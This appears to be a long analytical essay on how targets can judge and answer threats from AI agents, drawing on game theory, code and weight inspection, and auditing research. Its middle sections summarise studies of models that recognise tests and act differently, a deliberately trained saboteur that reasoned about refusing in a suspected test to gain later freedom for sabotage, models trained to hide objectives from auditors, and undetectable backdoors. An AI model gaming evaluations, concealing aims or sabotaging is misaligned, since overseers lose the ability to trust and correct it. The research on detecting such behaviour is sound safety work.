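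The accuracy scores also combine two kinds of error that harm a target to very different degrees. Suppose a target recognised blind threateners as accurately as these models answered SPARC's questions about obfuscated code, and erred equally often on blind and responsive ones. With o4-mini's 84.2%, f would be 0.158, just below the critical rate of 0.167, and the target would lose about 48 a year in the running example. With DeepSeek-V3's 81.7%, only 2.5 points lower, f would be 0.183, which is above the critical rate, so all eight responsive threateners would threaten and the target would lose about 721.

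Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's code from the previous round and revise its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score by any means, including misleading opponents through the way their code looked or worked. Only these agents wrote feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the deceiver is more capable than the reader.

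The readable code is only a small part of many AI agents. It passes each situation to a neural network and acts on the network's output, so whether the agent would threaten a target that won't give in depends on the network's weights.

### When a program sees only part of its opponent

A program may have only limited information about its opponent, perhaps from a few queries or from knowing which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving a program only a belief about its opponent, and they adapt DupocBot to this setting by adding a caution level. The new version searches for proofs about every program the belief allows, adds up the probabilities of those it can prove cooperative, and cooperates if the total reaches the caution level.

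This version lacks DupocBot's guarantee. Every program it counts as cooperative is cooperative, but if the belief is misleading, the actual opponent may not be one of those programs.

Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other lost 1. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a player's belief removes. They also simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common.

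Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if beliefs were based on textual similarities in the code, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the same unsolved problem in logic as CupodTrollBot. If the answer to that problem is the opposite of the one assumed, high transparency still produces cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

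More information helped in these experiments because a program that switched to defecting often looked different to its opponent, which then defected too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that looking adds nothing if both players can change how their programs act without changing what the other side observes. The only stable outcomes with unrandomised programs are then those that would be stable if the players had simply chosen actions. Partial access to a threatener's code is therefore useless to a target if the threatener can replace ALWAYS with MIMIC without changing what the target believes. A target that can choose what to look at should start with whatever would be hardest for the threatener to keep the same, such as the part of the code that uses information about the target.

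Agents also have more reason to be transparent in the Prisoner's Dilemma than when making threats. Two programs that would both cooperate benefit from recognising each other. A responsive threatener benefits when the target mistakes it for a blind one, so it will try to limit how much of its code the target sees, or control which parts.

### Does looking help?

Even perfect access to another agent's code can leave a target worse off. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. The paper assumes that, after simulating, the player makes its best response to what it learned.

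In one game, Row picks up or down and Column picks left or right. The first number in each pair is Row's payoff.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with left whatever Row plays, so if Row can't look, it expects left and plays down. Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row always looks first, Column does better to play right, because Row will see this and answer with up. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2, so looking leaves Row worse off even when it is free. When looking is free and optional, both outcomes are equilibria. When somebody pays Row to look, Row always does, and the outcome that is worse for Row is the only equilibrium left.

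Kovařík and colleagues show that this happens generally. A player who always looks and then makes its best response lets the other player move first. In games like Chicken, this removes the equilibrium that favours the player who looks, but it also removes a mixed equilibrium that is bad for both. The player who looks may therefore gain or lose, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

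A target's best response to ALWAYS is to concede, so a target known to read code and respond this way rewards threateners for ignoring how it would respond. Lin and colleagues built a general-purpose code reader, in which a language model reads an opponent's code and repeatedly rewrites its own program to respond better. It worked well when they tested it on games where both sides gain by coordinating. A target that used it against threateners would learn to concede to every constant program that carries out its threats.

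Whether the target should prefer not to read the threateners' code depends on how many threateners would rewrite themselves, and on what the target would do if it couldn't read the code. In the running example, suppose the target pays every constant program it reads, and m of the eight responsive threateners turn themselves into constant programs to take advantage of this. The target then loses 20 + 10m a year, which is at most 100. Without reading the code, it would lose 100 by paying everyone or 200 by refusing everyone, so it does no worse by reading the code.

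If blind threats came only once every two years, a target that reads code would lose 5 + 10m a year, where m is the number of threateners that rewrite themselves, and a target that refuses everyone would lose 50. Reading code is then better only if fewer than five threateners rewrite themselves. So a target should consider giving up its ability to read code only where blind threats are rare enough for refusing everyone to be a good policy. Threateners would also have to know that it had done so. Otherwise they would still submit constant programs, and the target would suffer harm each time it refused one.

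However, the damage comes from the target's best response, not from reading the code. A target that can commit to refusing certain programs, whatever it finds in them, doesn't have to stop reading them. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption limits how widely the results apply.

Reading another agent's code is much more clearly useful for checking whether a concession would work. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it isn't, Bobble takes everything. Without access to the code, she expects Bobble to cheat and walks away. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble cheats only 7% of the time.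 On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. The cost of simulating an agent affects how that agent behaves more than how often it is simulated.

A target about to pay has to trust the threatener to stop. Both sides benefit if the target can verify this by reading the threatener's code, since a threatener that really would stop can then collect from targets who would otherwise have refused. This check is usually safe. The same code may also show whether the threatener has bound itself to do the harm, but checking for that may encourage threateners to bind themselves.

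All this assumes that the shared code is the code the agent will run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side may supply fake source code, or change it after sharing it. The simulated program must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. They expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

### Showing code only to some readers

A target often can't read a threatener's code unless the threatener lets it. If the target pays only threateners it can verify as blind, only a blind committer gains by showing its code. Suppose nine in ten blind committers would show their code and no responsive threatener would. In the running example, a threatener that kept its code hidden would then have only about a 2% chance of being blind, and the target could refuse it with some confidence.

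In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain why this reasoning can fail. They imagine two countries close to war over some territory. One has an army that may be weak or strong. If it is strong, the country could avoid war by letting inspectors see this, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the other country could then attack. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and the two sides go to war even though full disclosure was possible. A blind committer may have a similar reason to hide its code, if showing the part that proves it is blind would also reveal a password or a security flaw.

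DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that decide what to reveal after reading the other side's program. The strong country would admit inspectors only if the other country's program was already committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. These outcomes include some in which nobody wastes anything on fighting, but also very unequal ones, so peace is possible but the target may dislike its terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems lack the necessary abilities.

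Conditional disclosure can also protect a target's own code. A refuser benefits from letting threateners read its code, because IF_PAID leaves a refuser alone only after finding out how it would respond. A target that would pay some threateners and refuse others may want to show its refusals without revealing which signs of blindness it accepts, because a mimic could copy them. It could show its whole program only to programs that provably make no threats, and show the others a proof that it refuses any threatener that would have spared a refuser. A responsive threatener that believed the proof would have no reason to threaten, but it would know that it was still worth trying to pass for blind.

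## What can AI agents learn from each other's weights?

A neural network's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They determine what the agent does, but not in a form anyone can simply read, so a target that obtains a threatener's weights can't search them for a rule about sparing targets that refuse. But it can run copies of the weights, and so appear to the same threatener as a target that will give in during one run and as one that will refuse during the next.

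A threatener that has the target's weights can do the same by sending its letter to 1,000 copies of the target and counting how many pay. In the running example (P = 10, H = 100, K = 2), a threatener that has bound itself would make the threat only if more than about 167 copies paid. Access to weights therefore helps responsive threateners predict better, which benefits targets that really do refuse.

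### A test on copies

The most direct test has five steps.

1. Set up a copy as the threatener runs it, with the same instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings.
2. Write a situation in which the agent could make a threat but nobody tells it to. Include a passage about how the target responded to earlier demands.
3. Make two versions that differ only in this passage. In one, the target paid every time. In the other, it refused every time and suffered the harm.
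4. Run each version many times and count the threats.
5. Repeat all this with different targets, demands and wordings, because a thousand runs of one story are evidence about only that story.

The copy has to read about the target's record before it decides whether to threaten, as Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires. The tester should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the target's accountant. If that changes the rate of threats as much as changing the target's record does, the copy is probably reacting to the wording.

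Suppose the copy threatens in 30% of runs when it reads that the target pays, and in 2% when it reads that the target refuses. Dividing 2% by 30% gives about 0.067, the share of this agent's threats to a payer that it would have made even if the target were known to refuse. This is below P/H (0.1), so refusing is the better policy. Each time the agent considers a target, a known refuser loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 on average, and a known payer loses 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the copy threatened refusers in 4% of runs, a refuser would lose 4 on average and paying would be better.

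A difference of two percentage points can therefore change the decision, and measuring a difference that small takes many runs. With 200 runs of each version, the tester might see 60 threats to the payer and four to the refuser. The 95% confidence interval for the refuser's true rate would then run from 0.5% to 5%, which includes the 3% rate at which the two policies cost the same. With 2,000 runs and 40 threats to the refuser, the interval narrows to 1.4% to 2.7%, and the target can be fairly confident that refusing is better.

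The number of runs needed to detect a two-point difference depends on how often the copy threatens at all. These figures give the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none.

| Threats when the target pays | Threats when the target refuses | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | about 400 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 50% | 48% | about 9,800 |

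The difference in the last row takes the most runs to detect and matters least, because an agent that threatens 48% of refusers barely takes the target's expected response into account, whether or not the difference is real. A tester who only wants to know whether the agent ever threatens refusers needs fewer runs. If the true rate were 2%, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing no threats in 149 runs.

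### How the test can mislead

The copy may recognise that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in all three commercial families, so later models may well do better. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

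A threatener that considers how its target is likely to respond, but wants to appear not to, has a reason to behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it never threatens real refusers, but the tester's copy of it recognises one test in five and then threatens the supposed refuser as often as it would a payer, in 30% of cases. The tester will see threats to refusers in 6% of runs and wrongly conclude that paying is the better policy. In this example, the test gives the wrong answer once the copy recognises more than one test in ten.

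Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage its developer, Anthropic, and published reasoning of this sort from it in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. In a simulated exchange, an employee ordered the model to release another model without authorisation. It refused after reasoning that the request might be a test and that, if so, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

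It is unclear how often recognising a test changes what models do. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same on benchmarks whether or not they had said they were in a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that saying it was in a test made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues made models score better on safety tests by training them on documents about how evaluators design tests, even though the models never mentioned a test. So a tester can't rely on a copy's written reasoning to show whether it recognised the test.

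*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also describes a partial remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A target needs the other agent's weights to try this, since it can't adjust activations through a chat window.

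The target may also run the copy under the wrong conditions. An instruction to carry out every threat can turn a responsive model into a blind committer without changing its weights, so a target that has the weights but not the instructions may be testing a different agent. Treutlein and colleagues trained three saboteurs on Anthropic's internal work. On coding tasks from outside users, two of the three committed clear sabotage less than 1% of the time. A tester who had only such tasks would have struggled to tell those two from harmless models.

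Some behaviour appears only in response to a rare trigger. If one situation in 10,000 contains the trigger, a tester who samples 1,000 situations has less than a 10% chance of including it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. A threatener with a special rule for one target would similarly treat that target differently from the rest. An automated investigator that could only chat with these models rarely discovered the favouritism. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

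### Auditing for hidden objectives

That experiment was part of a larger comparison of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit to. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't know what it was looking for. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

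| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that starts the model's replies for it in many ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

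Only the last tool in the table works on the model's internals, and it did harm, partly because the model then confessed to faults it didn't have. Other internal tools helped a little on the easiest group of models, where all five averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the strongest training against confession, the internal tools made the investigator slightly worse. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. An auditor who ignores the internals can still use the weights to run the model and make it continue plain text or finish a reply that someone else began.

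A target may do better than these rates because it starts with a specific question, namely whether its expected response affects the threat. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to check a hypothesis than to come up with the right one. In one case, a model faked its answers to impossible programming problems. An internal tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions and missed the behaviour. However, none of the 14 behaviours was a threat, and behaviour that researchers implant by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops on its own.

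Audits by conversation alone have sometimes succeeded. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic project from 2025, an automated agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. Treutlein and colleagues gave a human auditor two hours and about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, and he correctly sorted their three saboteurs from two benign models. The agent's summary and scores pointed to only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the incriminating ones. The auditor found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A target that tests copies should also read the threats as well as count them, since a copy may write down that it chose a firm because the firm always pays.

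Unlike these saboteurs, the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* was trained to hide its aims. It exploits known quirks of the scoring system used in its training, for example by recommending films in answers to unrelated questions. It almost never confessed, even to an automated questioner that knew what it was hiding. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found one feature that became active wherever the model exploited a quirk. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they didn't test whether finding it would have led an auditor to the model's hidden objective.

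A target could use such a feature for a second counterfactual test. It would look for a feature that becomes active when the copy reads that a target pays, suppress it, and see whether the threats stop. If they do, the expected payment was probably causing them. The result would be hard to interpret if the feature had several meanings, because suppressing it might stop the threats for some other reason.

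An audit that finds nothing wrong may still have missed something. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant behaviour in it that no feasible inspection will detect. When the inspector has the full weights, the proof covers only some simple kinds of network, so it doesn't settle what is possible in a large language model. The paper suggests verifying how the model was trained instead of inspecting the result, though this is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise.

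### Are these the weights in use?

All of this is useless if the threatener shows the target one set of weights and runs another. Most of the research is about a similar problem faced by customers of AI companies, whose provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

A customer can compare the text it receives with text from a reference copy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves, but the classifiers did no better than chance, at about 50% accuracy. In earlier work, the same method had distinguished entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, since the provider can instruct it to give any name. A test that compares the statistical distribution of outputs detected compressed versions of smaller models less than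 a fifth of the time. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that works better when providers substitute only some of the answers. A threatener that had retrained its model only on how to treat refusers might still pass, because its other answers would barely change.

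Replaying the computation is much more sensitive. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier runs its own copy of the model with the same random seed as the provider and compares the outputs word by word. This identifies a heavily compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds no work for the provider. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the provider also records details such as how many requests it processed together, so an honest output matches exactly and rounding can't explain a mismatch. This adds negligible work for the provider, but the provider has to cooperate, and the verifier needs the weights and the computing power to run them.

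Some replay methods compare fingerprints of the network's internal activity instead. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. A person could therefore write a threat by hand and pass it off as the model's.

In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor signs a statement of what software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues expect this to slow the model down less than cryptographic proofs would, but the operator has to use suitable hardware, and the target has to trust its manufacturer.

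A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. In late 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reported that such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of LLaMA-2. At 1,000 seconds per token, proving which model wrote a 300-token blackmail letter would take about three and a half days, which is too long for the victim in the Mechanical Blackmail, who has 24 hours.

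Researchers are trying to make such proofs practical. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) splits the computation into pieces and proves only a sample of them, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. It leaves open whether all computations that pass its checks produce the same words. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the publisher registers the weights with a trusted registrar before anyone makes a request, and each proof ties an output to the registered model.

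| Method | Cost | What the target has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | The price of the queries | The operator not recognising the test |
| Replay with a shared seed | Little or nothing for the operator, a full rerun for the target | The operator's cooperation, and its own copy of the weights |
| Hardware attestation | Lower than for cryptographic proofs | The maker of the hardware |
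| Cryptographic proof | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token in late 2025 | The proof capturing the whole computation |

Whichever method the target uses, it has to show that the inspected weights produced the threat. Proof that the agent runs on those weights today doesn't show that they produced a threat sent yesterday. The target also needs to see the instructions the model received.

### The owner behind the weights

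Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe an AI agent as acting for a principal, a person or group with aims of its own. The principal, rather than the agent, may have decided to make the threat, and the agent's weights contain no information about that decision.

Suppose that copies of an agent threaten every firm they read about, including known refusers. A target that tests the copies will conclude that the agent ignores how firms are expected to respond, and will pay 10. But if the owner gives the agent only the names of firms that have paid before, it would never have threatened a known refuser. Paying was then a mistake, even though the target's test of the model was accurate. The target can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the copies spare refusers, but the owner has sworn to threaten everybody and sends the letter anyway, overriding the model. A target that trusts the test will refuse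 and lose 100.

The developer's expectations about how targets will respond may also have shaped the model. If the developer kept whichever version collected the most money, and that version threatens everyone, its copies will seem to make threats regardless of how they expect targets to respond, even though the developer would have kept a different version if targets had refused. Testing for this requires repeating the training and selection with targets that refuse, which usually only the developer can do.

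A target therefore needs evidence about the owner as well as the model, such as who drew up the list of targets and what instructions the agent received. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws as commitment devices, alongside code and weights. If the owner is a company whose bylaws require it to carry out every threat, the target may learn more about whether the company will follow through by reading the bylaws than by running the model. To find out whether refusing could have prevented the threat, the target would have to ask why the company adopted those bylaws.

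## Can the target respond well without knowing the type?

All the evidence about a threatener's type can be missing or fake, so a target would be better off not needing it. Yudkowsky has proposed a response that doesn't depend on why the threatener made its demand. The target gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener doesn't gain by making the demand.

### Yudkowsky's rule

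Yudkowsky worked out the rule for the ultimatum game. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. The proposer demands $6, leaving $4. Always accepting such demands would encourage them, but always rejecting them would leave the responder with nothing, so Yudkowsky's responder accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair demand would have earned. The responder still gets $4 about five times in six.

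| Proposer's demand | Highest chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the rule to the game of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average, and Samin treats this as the fair value. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver gets an average of

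5p − 100(1 − p),

which stays below 2 as long as p is below about 0.971. Samin's driver therefore swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver averages 1.85 and would have done better with the coin. Samin's driver averages about −4, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

Samin uses "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. He says that a target should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it as it would any other threat, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the target's response. He argues that people will throw fewer stones at a target that ignores the inner workings of whatever threatens it.

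A commenter asked what a driver should do if a boulder rolls towards her car. She should obviously swerve every time, but that gives threateners a reason to look like boulders. Samin used the argument from origins to answer that an FDT agent swerves for natural boulders, but not for any that someone made, or became, to influence drivers. A target that makes this exception has to be able to recognise natural boulders, so it can't ignore the type.

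### What the rule costs

A target can still follow the rule without making exceptions. In the running example (P = 10, H = 100, K = 2, with two blind and eight responsive threats a year), the critical rate of K/(P + K), or 1/6, applies whether the target concedes by mistake or by lot. If it concedes just under 1/6 of the time, the responsive threateners stay away and the blind ones cost it about

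2 × (1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 100) = 170 a year.

The target loses 200 if it always refuses, 100 if it always concedes, and 56 if it uses the better classifier. So the rule is better for this target than always refusing, but worse than always conceding. The rule beats always conceding only when fewer than about 12% of the threats that a conceder receives are blind, and for always refusing the threshold is 10%.

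The rule helps much more when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat, because the target can then concede often without making threats worthwhile.

| K | Highest safe rate of conceding | Yearly cost to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 2 | 17% | 170 |
| 10 | 50% | 110 |
| 40 | 80% | 56 |
| 200 | 95% | 29 |

In the Mechanical Blackmail, the target only has to refuse about one letter in a thousand. It would then lose about $2,000 on average to a blind blackmailer, while a target that always refused would lose $1,000,000. Against ransomware, where K is close to zero, the rule is nearly the same as always refusing.

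This assumes that the blackmailer can't predict the draw. If she can, she will write only when the draw will lead the target to pay, so she will get $1,000 every time she writes.

A target that has some evidence about types can combine it with the rule. The worse classifier (s = 0.8 and f = 0.3) cost 640 a year because responsive threateners had a 30% chance of being paid. If the target pays only 55% of the threats that this classifier labels blind, responsive threateners' chance of being paid falls to 16.5%, they stay away, and the yearly cost drops to about 121. With the better classifier, the target can reduce its yearly cost from 56 to about 53 by also paying 7% of the threats labelled responsive.

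### The rule still depends on the threatener's payoffs

The rule doesn't depend on the threatener's motives, but the target needs to know P and K to apply it. Samin advises refusing if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise conceding so rarely that you are certain you aren't encouraging the threat.

Caution makes sense because overestimating K is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the target concedes just under 1/6 of the time, but K is really 1. The critical rate is then 1/11, so all eight responsive threateners make their threats and the target loses 850 a year. If it had conceded just under 1/11 of the time, it would have lost about 184.

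This gives threateners a reason to exaggerate K. One that really has K = 2 but persuades the target that K is 40 will be paid 80% of the time and earn 7.6 per threat. It earned the same amount against the better classifier when it perfectly disguised itself as a blind committer. The target may find it easier to check what a threatener stands to lose than what the threatener was thinking, but the threatener still wants to misrepresent what it stands to lose.

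Some demands come from people who lose nothing by following through. Another commenter's example is a lender who will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The commenter calls this a promise and not a threat, since the lender is only doing what is best for it, and Samin agrees. An owner who put K = 0 into the formula would never pay and would lose the house. An irrational agent that enjoys doing harm is similar, because refusing it doesn't remove any of its reasons to threaten. So before using the rule, the target has to check that the threatener wouldn't be happy to see it refuse.

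A threatener can also repeat its demand after each refusal. If the target makes a fresh draw each time, with a 1/6 chance of conceding, there is a 52% chance that it concedes by the fourth demand. The target should therefore draw once and stick to the result.

Sticking to the result is harder in bargaining, where the second offer may be better. Suppose a responder announces that after rejecting one unfair offer it will consider only fair ones. Samin notes that a proposer can then demand $9, get it about half the time, and settle for $5 otherwise, which averages $7. He suggests rejecting all opening offers, explaining the rule, and applying it only to the other side's final offer. The commenter who had raised the problem wasn't convinced, because people sometimes improve their offer for honest reasons, perhaps because their alternative turned out worse than they expected. The commenter knew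 of no rule that allows for this without being exploitable.

### Disagreements about fairness, and counter-policies

When a threatener has no claim on the target, the target can treat the threatener's fair gain as zero, as the calculations for the running example do. In bargaining, the two sides may sincerely disagree about what is fair. They will still agree most of the time if one thinks it deserves $5 of the $10 and the other thinks it deserves $6. But if each thinks it deserves $8, a responder following the rule accepts a demand for $8 less than a quarter of the time, although Samin expects agents with very different ideas of fairness to agree most of the time.

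A commenter feared that in complicated real disputes the parties would disagree so much about what is fair that the rule would destroy almost as much value as never giving in. The parties could narrow the gap by revising their ideas of fairness after rejections, but then each could gain by rejecting more. Samin thinks that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise its idea of fairness, and certainly not towards an unequal split. Refusing to revise protects it from exploitation but doesn't narrow the gap.

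A more serious objection, also raised against Kokotajlo's exploitation classifier, is that threateners can fix their own policies in advance and hope that targets adapt. For instance, a threatener might resolve to punish anyone who uses Yudkowsky's rule until they pay in full. A commenter on Samin's post argued that threateners and targets face essentially the same problem.

In the running example, the target loses 850 a year if all eight responsive threateners commit to threatening it whatever its policy. Each threatener loses almost nothing by doing so, because the target has chosen the probability of conceding at which a threatener breaks even. The target can make them lose more by conceding less often. If it concedes 10% of the time, a threatener loses 0.8 per threat on average, and the target's own loss when deterrence works rises only from 170 to 182.

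Another commenter suggested a simpler rule for the ultimatum game that leaves a wider margin. The responder accepts with a probability equal to the share offered, so it accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time. A proposer who demands $6 then averages $2.40. Samin says the rule works but makes the responder reject far more offers than necessary.

Samin argues that a threatener who understands the target will see that threatening punishment is a losing policy. This is convincing only if the threatener looks at the target's policy before fixing its own. The commenter who raised the symmetry granted that some differences, such as targets' ability to cooperate with each other, might favour targets, but thought that others might favour threateners.

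Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT, doubts that the rule generalises. He wrote that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but that he himself didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even informally. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought the answer might be a messy mixture of racing to commit and trading. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't resolve the underlying problem either, and had only described properties a solution would need.

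### Making conflict less harmful

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the target still suffers the full harm whenever the draw results in refusal. Another approach is to leave the demands and refusals as they are and try to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties interact that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have acted without it. The parties don't have to agree on who should yield or how likely a conflict is.

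*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets an expert commission decide whether to send the army to claim it. If only one country claims the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they fight a war and each gets −3. If both countries instead sent only their leaders to make claims, rival claims would do no damage and each country would get 1. But neither country will disarm alone, because the other could invade.

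Both parliaments can tell their commissions to send only leaders and to treat rival claims as if they were a war worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. A commission that would have yielded still yields, but if both would have gone to war, their leaders make rival claims instead and each country gets 1. Each parliament's instruction takes effect only if the other parliament gives the same one.

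The argument holds only if the commissions treat a harmless clash exactly as they would have treated a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that agents who expect conflict to do little harm may make larger demands from the start. Others would then refuse to join the agreement. One remedy is for each agent to show that it would have demanded just as much if the other side had not joined.

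The parties may also disagree about which of many possible improvements to use. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested several kinds of improvement on randomly generated two-player games. When the players could promise each other payments, improvements existed much more often, but agreeing on one tended to be harder because payments also let the players fight over how to share the gains.

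*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, it proposes a less wasteful outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of their successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still clash, but they settle for a struggle without the device.

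If the other side is a blind committer that can't renegotiate, a renegotiation program acts as it would have acted anyway, so the target neither gains nor loses by having been willing to renegotiate. A blind committer can renegotiate if its maker gave it a clause that accepts a harmless substitute for the threatened harm, though it would still make its threat whatever it expected the target to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that people or AI systems will make crude commitments early on that leave no room for such a clause. A malfunctioning system that can't stop when the target pays probably can't honour such an agreement either.

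### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

A target can sometimes make conflict less harmful without a formal agreement. It gives its AI agent an extra goal that doesn't matter to the target, and hopes that threateners will threaten that goal instead of the target's real ones. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it *surrogate goals* a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

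*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way at the same cost, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob's business is unharmed.

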